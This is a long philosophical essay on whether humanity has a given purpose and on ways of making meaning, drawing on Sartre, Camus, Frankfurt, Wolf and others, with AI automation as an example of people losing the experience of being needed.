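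### Would such a purpose degrade us?

In a 1957 lecture, the philosopher Kurt Baier argued that a purpose from God would be an insult. If a guest at a garden party asks a man in servant's livery "What are you for?", the question reduces him to a gadget, a domestic animal or a slave. It implies that other people set his goals and that his own wishes hardly count. Baier thought that creating people for a purpose likewise treats them merely as a means, which a perfectly good God would not do. If Baier is right, humanity has no purpose from God even if God exists.

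Most philosophers who have discussed the argument reject it, usually because someone can be treated as a means without being treated merely as a means. In *How God could assign us a purpose without disrespect* (2013), Metz gives the example of a customer who pays a barber for a haircut. The customer uses the barber as a means, but not merely as a means. Demanding the haircut at gunpoint would be closer to treating the barber merely as a means.

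Metz's earlier article considers several ways in which God might nevertheless treat people with disrespect:

- God might coerce them with threats of hell. Metz accepts that nobody could deserve endless punishment for a finite wrong, and advises defenders of purpose theory to give up eternal hell.
- The offer of heaven might be exploitative, like offering a starving person food in exchange for a kidney. But that offer is wrong because of what it asks for. It would be much less objectionable to offer the food in exchange for part-time work at a soup kitchen.
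- God might be condescending, which is closest to Baier's own worry. Metz replies that God could ask people to be good, explain that their goodness is valuable only if they choose it freely, and leave the decision to them.
- God might create people for a bad reason, like a couple who have a child because they want a musician in the family. It seems less disrespectful to have a child partly in the hope that there will be another good person in the world.

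These replies work best for a broad purpose such as being good. The Brazilian philosopher Sagid Salles has argued that God would face a dilemma. If everyone had the same purpose, some would be better placed to achieve it, which would be unfair. If God gave each person a purpose to suit their circumstances, a woman whose purpose was to be a human rights lawyer could not find as much meaning as a pianist. Metz answers that everyone could have the same purpose, with meaning depending on how much progress they made given their abilities. This is a reasonable answer, and Baier's argument still limits what God could want from us by ruling out that God made some people simply to wait on others.

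### Nozick's regress

Nozick's *Philosophical Explanations* (1981) contains an argument for something like God, based on the idea that meaning is a connection to something beyond oneself. Suppose a woman's life is meaningful because of her marriage. Her husband is a limited being, so he must get his importance from something else, such as teaching. The teaching gets its importance from what the pupils go on to do, and so on. If each limited source of meaning must get its meaning from a larger one, the chain can end only in something unlimited, which has nothing outside it.

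One reply is that a larger context may add meaning without supplying all of it. *God, Soul and the Meaning of Life* gives the example of overcoming an addiction, which is more meaningful if the person goes on to help others but has some meaning even if they don't. Another reply, which Nozick himself accepted, is that the chain could end in something valuable without being meaningful. A nurse's work might get its meaning from relieving pain, and we don't need to ask what gives the absence of pain its meaning.

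The last link also has a problem. A reader's letter in Reasonable Faith's *Is Life Absurd without God?* points out that people can ask what is so meaningful about glorifying God, just as they can about any ordinary activity. Stephen Maitzen's *On God and Our Ultimate Purpose* develops this idea, which comes from Nagel, and concludes that an ultimate purpose is incoherent, so even God could not give us one. If so, the lack of an ultimate purpose is like the lack of a largest number, and hardly something to mourn. Nozick could answer that nobody can step outside something that includes everything, but a person could still wonder why being connected to it matters.

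Even if the regress argument succeeds, it may not show that humanity was given a purpose. Its defenders often say the unlimited source is beyond description, and it is hard to see how such a source could also be a person with plans for us. Nozick also made the more modest point that limited things give only limited meaning and that "We may thirst for more". Many people do want more, but their wanting it is not evidence that anything could satisfy them.

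### Purpose without a traditional God

Aristotle's argument for a human purpose doesn't depend on a designer. In the *Nicomachean Ethics*, he notes that flute players, sculptors, eyes and hands each have a function, or characteristic work, and he thinks it would be strange if human beings had none. Since plants also feed and grow, and animals also perceive, he concludes that the human function is the active use of reason, and that a good human life is one of reasoning and acting well. If he is right, people have this purpose by nature, whether or not they choose it.

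The argument has well-known problems. Each player in a football team has a position, but it doesn't follow that the team has one. And as Bernard Williams pointed out, many things besides reason set humans apart, including making fire and killing for fun. Looking for what is unique to humans would be even less promising if machines came to reason as well as we do.

Later Aristotelians such as Philippa Foot offer a more plausible view, which avoids these problems by starting from how a species lives. A wolf that eats with the pack but never joins the hunt is defective as a wolf, and Foot argues that a person without courage or kindness is defective in a similar way. But a hermit can depart from the usual pattern of human life without doing anything wrong, and it isn't clear why anyone should care about being a good specimen. Foot's defenders can reply that we judge people's health by the standards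 of their species and nobody finds that mysterious. But most people already want to be healthy, so the comparison may not give someone who doesn't care about being a good specimen a reason to start.

Philip Goff's *Why? The Purpose of the Universe* (2023) argues from physics that the universe is somehow directed towards things of value. The strength of the force that holds atomic nuclei together can be expressed as the number 0.007. If it had been 0.006 or less, the universe would have contained only hydrogen, and if it had been 0.008 or more, the hydrogen would have fused into heavier elements and there would be no water. Several other constants seem to fall within the narrow range that permits life. Goff finds this too improbable to be a fluke. He doubts that an all-powerful and loving God would allow so much suffering, so he considers other explanations, such as a designer with limited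 powers, laws of nature with goals built into them, or a universe that is itself conscious.

The main rival explanation is that a vast number of universes exist with different constants. Some would permit life by chance, and observers could exist only in those. Goff thinks this is like walking into a casino, seeing someone roll one six after another, and inferring that the casino must be full of players, when other players would not make this person's luck any more likely. Critics respond that we could not have observed a universe without life. If a doorman let visitors in only when somebody had rolled a run of sixes, being let in would be evidence of a full casino. Philosophers still disagree about which comparison is better.

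Even if Goff is right, the universe might be directed towards life or consciousness in general and not towards us. In *Purpose in the Universe* (2015), Tim Mulgan accepts some traditional arguments that the universe has a purpose, but thinks that the universe's size and the amount of suffering in it are evidence against a God who cares about humans. He concludes that the universe has a purpose but humans are irrelevant to it, which would leave humanity without a given purpose. One worry about this view is that the less a purpose has to do with us, the harder it is to say what would count as evidence for it.

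### Does it matter if there was no purpose?

The case against a given purpose is therefore strong only for someone who already doubts that God exists and that nature sets purposes for us. James Tartaglia (2025) argues in *Neutral Nihilism* that if we have no given purpose, this is neither good nor bad, though it may be interesting, as it would be to learn that dinosaurs were brightly coloured.

Tartaglia's main argument is that judging human life as a whole would require an authoritative account of what human life is for. God could have such an account, and could see whether we were serving the purpose or getting in its way. If life has no purpose, there is no such account, so calling life purposeless cannot be a judgment on it. Calling it pointless to strike a wet match is a criticism because the person wants a flame, but if humanity has no cosmic goal, it isn't failing to reach one.

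Tartaglia also imagines two great artists who live identical lives, one in a world where humanity exists to create beauty and the other in a world where it exists for no purpose. He sees no reason for the second artist to care that her work serves no cosmic purpose, since making beautiful things is still a good way to spend a life. It would be different if the purpose came with a hidden reward, such as eternal life. Tartaglia suspects that people have found nihilism so terrible because they expected such a reward. He compares them to someone who has written nine thousand of the ten thousand letters that are supposed to save her life, and then learns that she will die at the end of the week regardless.

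This is a persuasive argument against despair, but it doesn't quite show that regret would be a mistake. Tartaglia says missing out on a good cosmic purpose is as trivial as not belonging to a species that lives for 150 years. Yet he also predicts that life-extension technology will be a huge commercial success, so he presumably doesn't think people are indifferent to a longer life. He also accepts that people can value things by human standards without cosmic support. By those standards, someone could think it would have been good to have a loving creator. Metz similarly regards the absence of cosmic meaning as the absence of something good, though not something to worry about very much.

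Tartaglia is equally critical of people who find nihilism cheering. The journalist Wendy Syfret, who wrote *The Sunny Nihilist*, was overwhelmed by stress on the way home from work when she thought, "I'm just a chunk of meat hurtling through space on a rock", and felt immediate relief. Tartaglia thinks she had been judging herself by an oppressive idea of a meaningful life and was glad to be rid of it. If that is right, nihilism consoles only people who once believed in such a meaning. It would offer little comfort to a mathematician who never thought that humanity existed for anything.

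### Have machines taken nothing?

If humanity never had a given purpose, machines cannot have taken it away. This could comfort someone who believed that humans existed to discover the laws of nature and who now watches AI models discover them instead. Machines could still have taken away something other than a given purpose.

Even if humanity had a given purpose, machines would probably not take it away. Many defenders of purpose theory think that God wants people to choose freely to be good. Metz (2000) points out that God would then need our help in one sense, because even an all-powerful being could not make a person's free choice for them. A machine could not make that choice either. Aristotle's human function is similar, because it lies in reasoning well and not in the results, and people can still reason well even if machines do too. Machines could take over only a purpose that consists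 in getting something done, such as feeding the hungry.

Even if humanity never had a given purpose, machines could still have taken something from people, because being needed is separate from having a given purpose. A paper-knife in an office that no longer receives letters still has the purpose its maker gave it, but nobody needs it. A boulder that happens to hold up the hillside above a village wasn't put there for any purpose, but the villagers would be much worse off without it. People can be needed in the same way, wherever humanity came from.

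A man who has interpreted for his mother at medical appointments for thirty years has made her better off, whether or not the universe has a purpose. If she starts using translation software that works just as well, she no longer needs him to interpret. He has then lost something he had, even if the universe has no purpose.

Tartaglia's own argument supports this. He says that a strong swimmer who sees a drowning child has every reason to act, even if nihilism is true, because ordinary reasons don't depend on cosmic ones. Ordinary losses don't depend on cosmic purpose either. If rescue drones always reached the child first, nobody would need the swimmer, and that would be a loss for the swimmer even without a cosmic purpose to lose.

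Roles can also give people a purpose that is neither cosmic nor entirely their own invention. Indiana University's *Meaning, Purpose, & Belonging* gives the example of vets, whose aim is to help sick and injured animals. People choose to become vets, but that aim comes with the job. If machines treated every animal, vets could keep their title but lose most of the purpose their role gave them.

The mother was better off at her appointments, and this was worth something even if it served no larger end. A defender of the inference who claimed that being needed was valuable only because it served something ultimate would be repeating the mistake in Nozick's regress. Appealing to value nihilism would not help, since it would undermine self-made meaning too.

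A better objection is that we shouldn't want people to need us. It would be good if no child were ever in danger of drowning, and the mother may well prefer to manage by herself. This is true, but an improvement for one person can still be a loss for another, so the son can be glad for his mother and still miss being needed.

However, being needed is not always worth missing. Being useful isn't degrading, and, as Metz observes, we don't insult strangers by asking what they do for a living, although we are in effect asking how they contribute to society. Baier's man in livery is insulted because the question he is asked treats him as nothing more than his use. The warehouse worker might recognize that treatment. Losing the job of picking orders may take away little of value apart from the wages and the coworkers' company, but that is because of what the job was like. The loss would be just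 as small if God had created humanity for a purpose.

The mathematician's case is different, because the eleven years of work on the problem were a reason to get up early even if humanity had no given purpose during that time. Once the model found the proof, other mathematicians no longer needed someone to find it, though nothing about the purpose of the universe had changed.

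## Ways of making meaning from within

The mathematician has lost something, whether or not anyone made humanity for a purpose. The other half of the consoling reply is that a person can make new meaning, and several philosophers have described how. Some call for a decision and others for a change of attitude. One thinks people can do little to create meaning directly, because they cannot choose what they care about.

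### The problem of value nihilism

Suppose a man loses his religious faith and decides to make restoring old boats the purpose of his life. If value nihilism is true, neither the boats nor his decision has any value.

A method for making meaning can avoid this problem by starting from a weaker nihilism, which denies only that humanity has a given purpose. The boats' worth may then come from something other than his choice, so the meaning is only partly self-made. Alternatively, the method can include an explanation of how valuing something creates new value.

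The British philosopher Derek Parfit thought no such account could succeed. He held that there are objective truths about what we have reason to want and do, and that without them nihilism would be true and nothing would matter. *Does Anything Really Matter?* (2016) collects replies from philosophers he criticized, including Sharon Street, who thinks things matter because creatures like us value them. Someone who agrees with Parfit can still advise the man to restore boats, but only if doing so is already good in some way.

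### Creating new values

Friedrich Nietzsche saw nihilism as an event in European history as well as a doctrine. In a notebook entry of 1887, published after his death in *The Will to Power*, he described it as the highest values devaluing themselves, so that people ask "why?" and find no answer. He thought Christianity had caused its own collapse. Christian morality had given each person an absolute value and each misfortune a meaning. But it had also trained people to be truthful, and over the centuries they examined Christian beliefs and found they could no longer accept them.

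Nietzsche thought people then wrongly concluded that existence had no meaning at all. One interpretation of existence had failed, but they had mistaken it for the only one possible.

Nietzsche's remedy for nihilism was to create new values. A speech in *Thus Spoke Zarathustra* describes three stages. The spirit begins as a camel, which takes on the heaviest duties. It then becomes a lion and fights a dragon that has "Thou shalt" on every scale. The lion can win the freedom to create values but cannot create any, so it has to become a child, who can start afresh. The stages represent a person who takes inherited values seriously, then rejects their authority, and finally lives by new ones. A monk who left his order and spent the next thirty years denouncing it would have reached only the second stage.

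The child could create any values at all, so the new values need some kind of test. Many readers find one in *The Gay Science*, where Nietzsche imagines a demon telling you that you will live your life again countless times, with every pain and joy in the same order. Someone who would welcome this news does not need life to lead to anything else, but despair at it would be a reason to live differently.

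On this view, meaning comes from esteeming things. Zarathustra says that things have value only because people esteem them, and that existence would otherwise be a hollow nut. History offers some support, since Homeric warriors and medieval monks lived by very different values and neither group found them in nature. But this shows only that people create standards, and a value nihilist can accept that while holding that all the standards are mistaken.

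Nietzsche also ranks values by whether they express strength and love of life or weakness and resentment. He does not seem to treat this ranking as another invention, so his method probably depends on a weaker form of nihilism. He thought few people could create values, so his view offers little comfort to everyone else.

### Choosing and committing

Sartre asks everyone to make their own meaning. He thinks nobody can avoid choosing, because refusing to choose is also a choice. His lecture "Existentialism Is a Humanism" describes a student who came to him for advice during the war. The student's brother had died in the German offensive of 1940, and the student wanted to avenge him by joining the Free French in England. But his mother, whose husband was inclined to collaborate with the Germans, lived only for him. He would certainly help one person if he stayed, whereas if he left he might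 help a whole nation or might end up filling in forms in an office in Algiers.

Sartre argues that no doctrine could determine whether the student should stay with his mother or leave to fight. Christian doctrine requires him to love his neighbour, but that could mean his mother or his compatriots. Kant tells him to treat people as ends and never merely as means, but he risks treating the soldiers who fight on his behalf as means if he stays, and his mother as a means if he leaves.

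The student proposed to follow whichever feeling was stronger. Sartre objected that the student could only know he loved his mother enough to stay by staying, so the feeling could not guide the decision. Sartre told him, "You are free, therefore choose".

The meaning then comes from what the person does. Sartre argues that love and talent exist only in people's actions. Racine's genius, he says, is the series of his tragedies, and we have no reason to credit him with another that he did not write. A person makes a life by committing to an undertaking and carrying on with it, with no guarantee that it will succeed or that others will continue it. This method has the practical advantage of requiring no enthusiasm at the start, so even a widower who feels nothing can begin by volunteering at a food bank.

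Sartre adds that people who choose for themselves also choose for everyone, so a man who marries commits humanity to monogamy. He argues that we always choose what we think is better, and that nothing can be better for us unless it is better for all. Because we choose for everyone, he says, choosing involves anguish, like that of an officer who orders an attack.

Neither premise is plausible. A smoker can light a cigarette while thinking it would be better not to, and a man can marry while thinking that his brother should stay single. Still, anyone who thinks a choice was right should accept that it would have been right for another person in exactly the same position. This principle rules out making exceptions for oneself, but it does not mean that people are legislating for humanity when they choose.

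Critics told Sartre that his values were not serious because he chose them himself. He replied that he was very sorry, but if there is no God, somebody has to invent values. His reply overlooks the possibility that nobody can invent them.

His comparison with painting is a better answer. No rule tells a painter in advance which picture to paint, yet we can judge the picture once it exists. A person might likewise make something worthwhile of a life without following a plan. But we judge the picture by standards that the painter did not create by painting it. The comparison therefore fits a weaker nihilism better than it fits the claim that nothing has value until someone chooses it.

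Sartre himself seems to rely on a standard that nobody chose. He argues that people who recognize that values depend on them can consistently will only freedom, and must will it for themselves and others. If so, nobody could honestly build a life on tyranny. But it isn't clear why someone who creates values has to value the power to create them. A novice who takes a vow of obedience uses her freedom to give much of it up, and she may do so knowingly. And if freedom is valuable whatever anyone chooses, people do not invent all their values.

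A 2017 video by the YouTube channel Kurzgesagt popularized the phrase "optimistic nihilism", the idea that if the universe has no purpose, we get to decide on one and might as well enjoy the time we have. This is a simplified version of Sartre's method that keeps the freedom but leaves out most of the responsibility.

### Living without an answer

In *The Myth of Sisyphus*, Albert Camus (1942) describes how to live without meaning rather than how to make it, although people often group him with Sartre. He starts from what he calls the absurd, a conflict between the human demand for an explanation and a world that does not supply one. The book opens with the question of whether people who believe that existence is absurd should therefore kill themselves.

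Camus concludes that people should not try to escape the conflict between their demand for meaning and a world that does not meet it. Suicide ends the conflict by removing the person who makes the demand, and religious faith ends it by pretending that the demand has been met. He wants people to keep the conflict clearly in view instead.

His model is Sisyphus, whom the gods condemned to push a rock up a hill forever. In one version of the myth, Sisyphus was allowed to leave the underworld to punish his wife, but when he saw the sun and the sea again, he refused to go back. He lived by the sea for years before Mercury dragged him back down.

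Camus is interested in Sisyphus's walk back down the hill, when he has time to think. Sisyphus knows that the rock will never stay at the top, and he despises the gods who sent him there. Camus says that at those moments he is "superior to his destiny". If Sisyphus hoped to succeed, he would be spared the torment, but he would also lose this superiority.

In *The Myth of Sisyphus*, Camus draws three consequences from the absurd: revolt, freedom and passion. Revolt means refusing either to accept the absurd or to deny it. Freedom comes from giving up hope, since a person who expects no reward in eternity doesn't need to arrange their life around earning one. Passion means taking in as much of the world as possible, because for Camus what counts is "not the best living but the most living".

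Camus's method has the advantage of not requiring the belief that a choice creates value. But if there is no scale of values, lucid revolt is no better than comfortable self-deception. Camus obviously thinks it is better, and he seems to rely on the value of honesty or courage. In *The Rebel* (1951), he acknowledged a related difficulty, that someone who tries to derive a rule of action from the absurd will find murder a matter of indifference.

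Camus compares Sisyphus with a modern worker who does the same tasks every day, and whose fate is tragic only in the rare moments when he is conscious of it. A warehouse worker could have met repetitive work with the defiance Camus saw in Sisyphus. That defiance is less useful once robots have taken the job, because the worker still needs an income and Sisyphus did not.

Thomas Nagel agrees with Camus that life is absurd, but disagrees about why it is absurd and how we should respond. In "The Absurd" (1971), he first rejects a common argument that life is absurd because nothing we do now will matter in a million years. If so, he argues, then by the same reasoning nothing that will be true in a million years matters now, including the fact that our actions will not matter then.

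Nagel locates the absurd within each person. A situation is absurd when pretension and reality clash, as when a man's trousers fall down while the king is knighting him. We can hardly help taking our careers, health and appearance seriously. Yet we can always step back and notice that we cannot justify the standards behind this seriousness without relying on them. Nagel thinks a mouse's life is not absurd because a mouse cannot step back in this way.

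A larger purpose would not help, because we could step back from that as well. Nagel recommends returning to our lives with a certain irony, as someone who has studied arguments that the external world may not exist goes on using tables and chairs. He finds Camus's defiance romantic and slightly self-pitying. If nothing matters from a cosmic point of view, that fact does not matter either and does not call for heroism. In *Absurdity, Incongruity and Laughter*, Plant (2009) develops this criticism and argues that humour is an appropriate response.

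Nagel's ironic approach demands less than any other because it leaves people's ordinary reasons unchanged. It therefore suits people who still have pursuits to return to. A mathematician halfway through a promising proof can smile at how much it seems to matter and then go back to work. Once an AI model has finished the proof, irony might make the loss easier to bear, but it would not give the mathematician anything to do next.

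### Wanting and caring

In *The Meaning of Life*, Richard Taylor (1970) uses Sisyphus to explain how meaning could come from desire. Moncavo (2020) reports Metz's view that this is probably the most widely read discussion of the subject among contemporary philosophers. Taylor treats the original punishment as a perfect image of meaninglessness because nothing comes of it. Carrying a pebble up the hill for ever would be just as meaningless, even though it would take little effort. If the stones stayed at the top and became part of a beautiful and lasting temple, the work would have a point.

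Taylor then supposes that the gods take pity on Sisyphus and put a substance in his veins that makes him want to roll stones. He can now do what he wants forever, although the stones still roll back down. At first Taylor says that this adds no meaning, because only Sisyphus's view of the work has changed.

He reconsiders after comparing Sisyphus with other living things. Certain glow-worms in New Zealand caves spend months catching insects, live as adults for a day or two, lay eggs and die, so that more glow-worms can do the same. People raise children who will raise children, and every temple they build eventually crumbles, so if meaning requires a lasting result, nobody has much of it.

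A lasting result wouldn't be as good as it sounds, either. Taylor imagines Sisyphus with his temple finished and nothing to do but admire it forever, and concludes that he would be infinitely bored. So perhaps his strange desire to roll stones was what he needed after all.

Taylor advises looking at a life from the point of view of the person living it, rather than asking what it adds up to from the outside. A family whose farm is now in ruins did not need it to last for ever while they were building it, because they were interested in the next fence or calf. Likewise, a migrating bird would gain nothing from a comfortable cage with plenty of food, because it wants to fly. This kind of meaning is fairly safe from machines as long as the person wants the activity itself, as Sisyphus does, and does not mind who gets the result.

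The argument about boredom is weaker. Sisyphus is bored because he has nothing left to do, but he could build a second temple. His life would then have both activity and results, which seems better than rolling stones that always fall. The example shows that people need something to do, but not that what they accomplish is unimportant. Many philosophers also use the contented Sisyphus as a counterexample to the view he illustrates. Taylor later came to think that meaning requires creative activity.

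There is also the practical difficulty that Sisyphus got his desire from the gods, and Taylor does not explain how a person who has lost interest in everything could get one. Harry Frankfurt (2005) says more about this in *Taking Ourselves Seriously*, although he is explaining what makes things important to us rather than offering a theory of meaning as such.

Frankfurt distinguishes caring from wanting. Someone may want to flick a crumb off the table but would not mind if the desire disappeared. People who care about something want to go on wanting it. A woman who cares about learning the violin treats losing interest as a lapse and tries to revive her interest. Caring gives people's lives continuity because it commits them to guiding their own desires over time.

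Frankfurt argues that things are important to people only because of what they care about. Who wins a baseball batting title matters to people who care about baseball. Vitamins were important to the ancient Greeks, who had never heard of them, but only because the Greeks cared about their health. He thinks nothing is important in itself. He argues that a thing is important only if it makes an important difference, since many differences are trivial. To tell whether that difference is important, we would need to know whether some further difference is important, and so on without end. He thinks only what people care about can stop this regress.

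This regress argument does little to decide between Frankfurt and an objectivist. As with Nozick's regress, the objectivist could stop it at something good in itself, such as relief from pain. Frankfurt would reply that the pain is important because people cannot help caring about it.

For someone trying to make meaning, the most awkward part of Frankfurt's view is that caring is often involuntary. This is especially true of love, which for him can be directed at a person, an ideal, a tradition or almost anything else. Children are valuable to their parents because their parents love them. Parents do not usually judge their children to be valuable first and then decide to love them. People can do things that make love more likely, but they cannot start or stop loving just by deciding to. What they love also has no equivalent substitute, so another child cannot replace a daughter who has died.

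In Frankfurt's method, people start by asking what they already care about. This is a question of fact, and they can get the answer wrong. They may find that two things they love conflict, that something they love is not what they thought it was, or that they have misunderstood themselves. A lawyer who thinks she loves justice might discover, after moving to a dull but important post, that she mainly loved winning. Once people know themselves and the things they care about as well as they can, Frankfurt thinks there is nothing else to get right. In his view, they should then accept what they wholeheartedly love and act on it, because love gives them final ends, which are things worth pursuing for their own sake.

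The view fits how people usually acquire their deepest commitments, and it explains why advice to "find a new passion" can be irritating. It is also less bleak than it may seem for people who have lost a passion. Bernard Williams held that people's reason to go on living comes from their projects. Frankfurt thinks this is backwards except for people who are seriously depressed. In his view, most of us love being alive for no reason, and we look for worthwhile projects because we intend to go on living and would rather not be bored. So losing a project does not by itself remove the reason to look for another.

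### How valuing could create value

A value nihilist can accept everything Frankfurt says about how people care and still ask why caring should make anything valuable. Constructivists offer the most careful answer, which is that truths about what people have reason to do depend on the standpoint of someone who already values things. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Constructivism in Metaethics*, the view's attraction is that such truths could have authority over people and still be independent of what they actually judge.

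Street begins with the claim that valuing an end partly consists in taking oneself to have a reason for the necessary means. Suppose a runner says she values finishing a marathon and knows she cannot finish without training, yet sincerely sees no reason at all to train. We would doubt that she really values finishing.

Further conclusions follow from her values and the facts, whether or not she notices them. If she has a small fracture in her foot and running on it will keep her out of the race, she has a reason to rest, even if she is certain she should train. For Street, a claim about someone's reasons is true when it follows from that person's practical point of view in this way. Schwartz and Velasco (2018) think Street left this idea too informal, and try to make it precise by defining "ought" in terms of what a person's practical commitments entail.

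Street can therefore agree with the nihilist that nothing had value before there were creatures to value things, but she denies that nothing matters now. The laws of physics allow a player to move a bishop along a row, but the rules of chess make the move illegal. A player who insisted that no move is "really" illegal would have misunderstood the word. The comparison isn't perfect, because it is much harder to stop valuing things altogether than to stop playing chess. Someone who did, perhaps in a severe depression, would have no practical point of view from which reasons could follow, so on Street's account they would have no reasons at all.

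Street's view also makes reasons depend on the values a person starts with. Philosophers often discuss an imaginary Caligula who wants above all to torture people for fun and whose values are perfectly consistent. Street accepts that he would have a reason to torture people, although she thinks real human beings are very unlikely to be like him.

Christine Korsgaard hopes to avoid that conclusion by showing that everyone who values anything has to value humanity. Her argument in *The Sources of Normativity* (1996) runs roughly as follows:

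1. People can step back from any desire and ask whether to act on it, so they need reasons.
2. Their reasons come from their practical identities, the descriptions under which they value themselves, such as "mother", "Catholic" or "mathematician".
3. They can give up any one of these identities, but without any identity they would have no reasons at all.
4. They need such identities because they are human beings who reflect on what to do. So anyone who acts for a reason already treats their own humanity as valuable.
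5. Reasons are the kind of thing that people can share, so they must value humanity in others too.

The third step describes a familiar experience. A man who has thought of himself as a miner for forty years may find, when the pit closes, that he no longer knows why he should do anything in particular. But the fourth step is doubtful, because needing an identity in order to act does not obviously commit him to valuing that need. Street rejects the argument for a similar reason, since she thinks no particular values follow just from being someone who values things.

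These accounts explain how people come to have reasons, but even if one of them is correct, a meaningful life may require more than having reasons. Evers's argument implies that constructivists can hold standards for meaning that a person cannot meet just by choosing to.

### What should the mathematician do?

The difference between Sartre and Frankfurt matters a good deal for the mathematician. Sartre would have little sympathy if the mathematician said, "I was a year away from the proof." In his view, the partial results count because the mathematician proved them, but the proof that might have followed counts no more than the tragedy Racine did not write. The mathematician could start on another problem, explain the model's proof to students or leave mathematics. For Sartre, nothing marks one of these as the right choice, so the mathematician should pick one and begin.

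Sartre says that "one need not hope in order to undertake one's work", but he also tells people to rely only on what is within their power or probable enough to make their action feasible. If a model is almost certain to prove the next theorem first, trying to beat it fails that condition, even for a mathematician willing to work without hope. The mathematician could still commit to understanding the theorem, or to finding a proof that students can follow.

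Frankfurt would first ask what the mathematician cared about during those eleven years. In his sense, to love something is to want what is good for it and to benefit when it flourishes. If the mathematician loved mathematics, the model's proof is good news. To test this, the mathematician could imagine choosing between having the model solve the problem now and leaving it unsolved for another century. A mathematician who would rather leave it unsolved cared more about being the one to solve it than about the answer. Most people would probably find that they cared about both.

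If the mathematician mainly wanted to understand why the theorem is true, the obvious next step is to read the proof. Frankfurt has no quick remedy for a mathematician who mainly wanted to be first, because that desire can't be dropped at will and another problem may not replace this one. The mathematician can only try things that might come to matter, and wait to see whether any of them does.

Suppose the university then asks the mathematician to run a weekly class for local schoolchildren, and the mathematician has no feelings about it either way. Sartre would not accept the lack of feeling as a reason to refuse, because he thinks commitment consists in what a person does. Frankfurt could recommend trying the class as an experiment. But if the mathematician still had to struggle through every lesson a year later, Frankfurt would conclude that the class had not become important to them,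 whereas Sartre would count the year of teaching as a commitment. Sartre says that deciding to love someone by staying with them is nearly the same as merely acting as if you love them.

Frankfurt is more convincing here, because many people take up a worthy cause and find that they don't care about it. But Sartre is right that they often could not have known this without trying.

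## Objections to self-made meaning, and the replies

Suppose the mathematician agrees to teach the weekly class and comes to love it. On the simplest subjectivist view, the class now makes the mathematician's life meaningful, but counting bathroom tiles would do the same for someone who came to love that. Most objections to self-made meaning start from cases like the tiles, where caring about something doesn't seem to be enough to make a life meaningful. These objections work best as tests of particular pursuits, because teaching the class may meet a standard that counting tiles does not.

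### Arbitrary choices

The Canadian philosopher Charles Taylor argues in *The Ethics of Authenticity* that choosing something cannot make it matter. He admires the ideal of being true to oneself but thinks people often pursue it in ways that defeat it.

Nobody can make something significant just by deciding that it is. If someone said that the most significant thing a person can do is wiggle their toes in warm mud, we wouldn't understand them unless they explained why, perhaps by saying that mud is the element of the world spirit, and their explanation could be wrong. Similarly, a man who is the only person in the world with exactly 3,732 hairs on his head could hardly build an identity on that. He could build one on playing Beethoven's Hammerklavier sonata like nobody else, or on reviving the traditions of his ancestors. The hairs might matter if his society held the number 3,732 sacred,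 but only because of that link to the sacred.

Charles Taylor calls the background that makes such claims intelligible a "horizon", and he argues that even the ideal of choosing for oneself needs one. People who take pride in shaping their own lives assume that this is nobler than following the crowd, and their choice is not what makes it nobler. The choice must also concern something important, so ordering steak instead of poutine does not make someone a Nietzschean creator of values. Taylor criticises people who defend gay relationships by saying that any freely chosen option is as good as any other. In his view, this defence makes sexual orientation no more important than a preference for tall or blonde partners. He thinks a better defence would look at what those relationships are like.

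This is a good argument against the idea that nothing has value until someone chooses it. Sartre's student agonized over his choice because his mother and the Free French both already mattered to him. The argument is less effective against Frankfurt, who thinks people mostly don't choose what they care about. A father's love for his children, which he never chose, gives him a background against which the choice of a job or a town matters.

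Charles Taylor would reject this because he thinks neither feelings nor decisions can settle what is significant. But his examples show only that a person cannot make one thing significant in isolation from everything else that people care about. The whole background could still depend on what people care about. Similarly, nobody can make "breakfast" mean "umbrella" by deciding to, yet words have meanings only because people use them in certain ways.

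Taylor also admits that he has not shown that any particular issue has to be taken seriously, only that something beyond the self must matter. *Challenging Taylor's Ontology of Common Sense* argues that his moral outlook depends on an appeal to common sense, and that this is too risky. The appeal seems safe enough for the example of toes and mud, where almost everyone agrees, but it would be less useful for deciding whether competitive video gaming is a good way to spend one's twenties, because people disagree about that.

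His argument does supply a reasonable way to test a pursuit, by asking whether people can explain what is good about it by connecting it with other things that matter. The mathematician's class passes easily because the children learn something and the mathematician can explain why it is worth learning.

### Trivial pursuits

Wolf (2010), in *Meaning in Life and Why It Matters*, describes a man who lives to copy *War and Peace* by hand and a woman who lives for her pet goldfish. Both find this fulfilling. Wolf suspects that readers will hesitate to criticize people who could almost be real, so she relies mainly on "Sisyphus Fulfilled", her name for Richard Taylor's Sisyphus after the gods have injected him with a love of rolling stones. The work no longer bores him, but it still achieves nothing. His life could not feel any better to him, so whatever it lacks must be something other than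 a feeling.

Metz has collected many similar examples from other philosophers, and Evers quotes the list. It includes memorizing the dictionary, lining up balls of torn newspaper, recounting the tiles on the bathroom floor, keeping exactly 3,732 hairs on one's head, eating one's own excrement, and expanding a farm for ever, with each corn crop fattening hogs that pay for another cornfield. If the right attitude were enough, any of these could be the centre of a highly meaningful life.

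Wolf thinks meaning comes from loving something worthy of love and engaging with it in a positive way. The thing's value must come from outside the person, but the thing needn't be grand, and caring for one frail parent is enough. The person also has to care about it. Suppose Sisyphus's stone happens to scare away vultures that would otherwise attack a nearby town. Wolf doubts this would make his life more meaningful if he took no interest in the town. She thinks people want this kind of meaning partly because they tend to look at their lives from the outside and hope to see something others could appreciate.

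The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy surveys several subjectivist replies. Some subjectivists accept that the hair-keeper's life is meaningful. Others say that meaning requires a desire that is part of the person's identity and makes life worth continuing. This rules out most idle hobbies, but it doesn't rule out Sisyphus Fulfilled, who lives for nothing but rolling his stone. A third group appeals to the attitudes of a community instead of an individual. But a whole village might take up tile-counting, and a painter's life doesn't seem to become meaningless because her neighbours despise her work.

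Few people will accept that the hair-keeper's life is meaningful, and under the other replies too many trivial pursuits still count as meaningful. So the triviality objection probably succeeds against subjectivism about meaning. Caring about something does not guarantee that it will make a person's life meaningful.

### Does value have to be objective?

Evers argues that the trivial cases don't prove that some pursuits have objective value, meaning value that doesn't depend on anyone's attitudes or standards. The cases show that meaningful lives involve some activities and not others, but they don't show what kind of fact this is.

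The philosopher Aaron Smuts rejects subjectivism about meaning because of such cases, and proposes that a life is meaningful if the world is better off for it. He says this view involves a strong commitment to realism about value. Evers replies that someone could use the same test while believing that "better" expresses a human attitude. Metz's theory can be separated from objective value in the same way. Metz summarizes it in Morioka's collection *Reconsidering Meaning in Life* (2015) as the view that great meaning comes from using reason to engage positively with fundamental conditions of human existence, such as space-time, communication or community. Evers could accept that as a standard for a meaningful life and add that some people hold it, but nothing further makes it correct.

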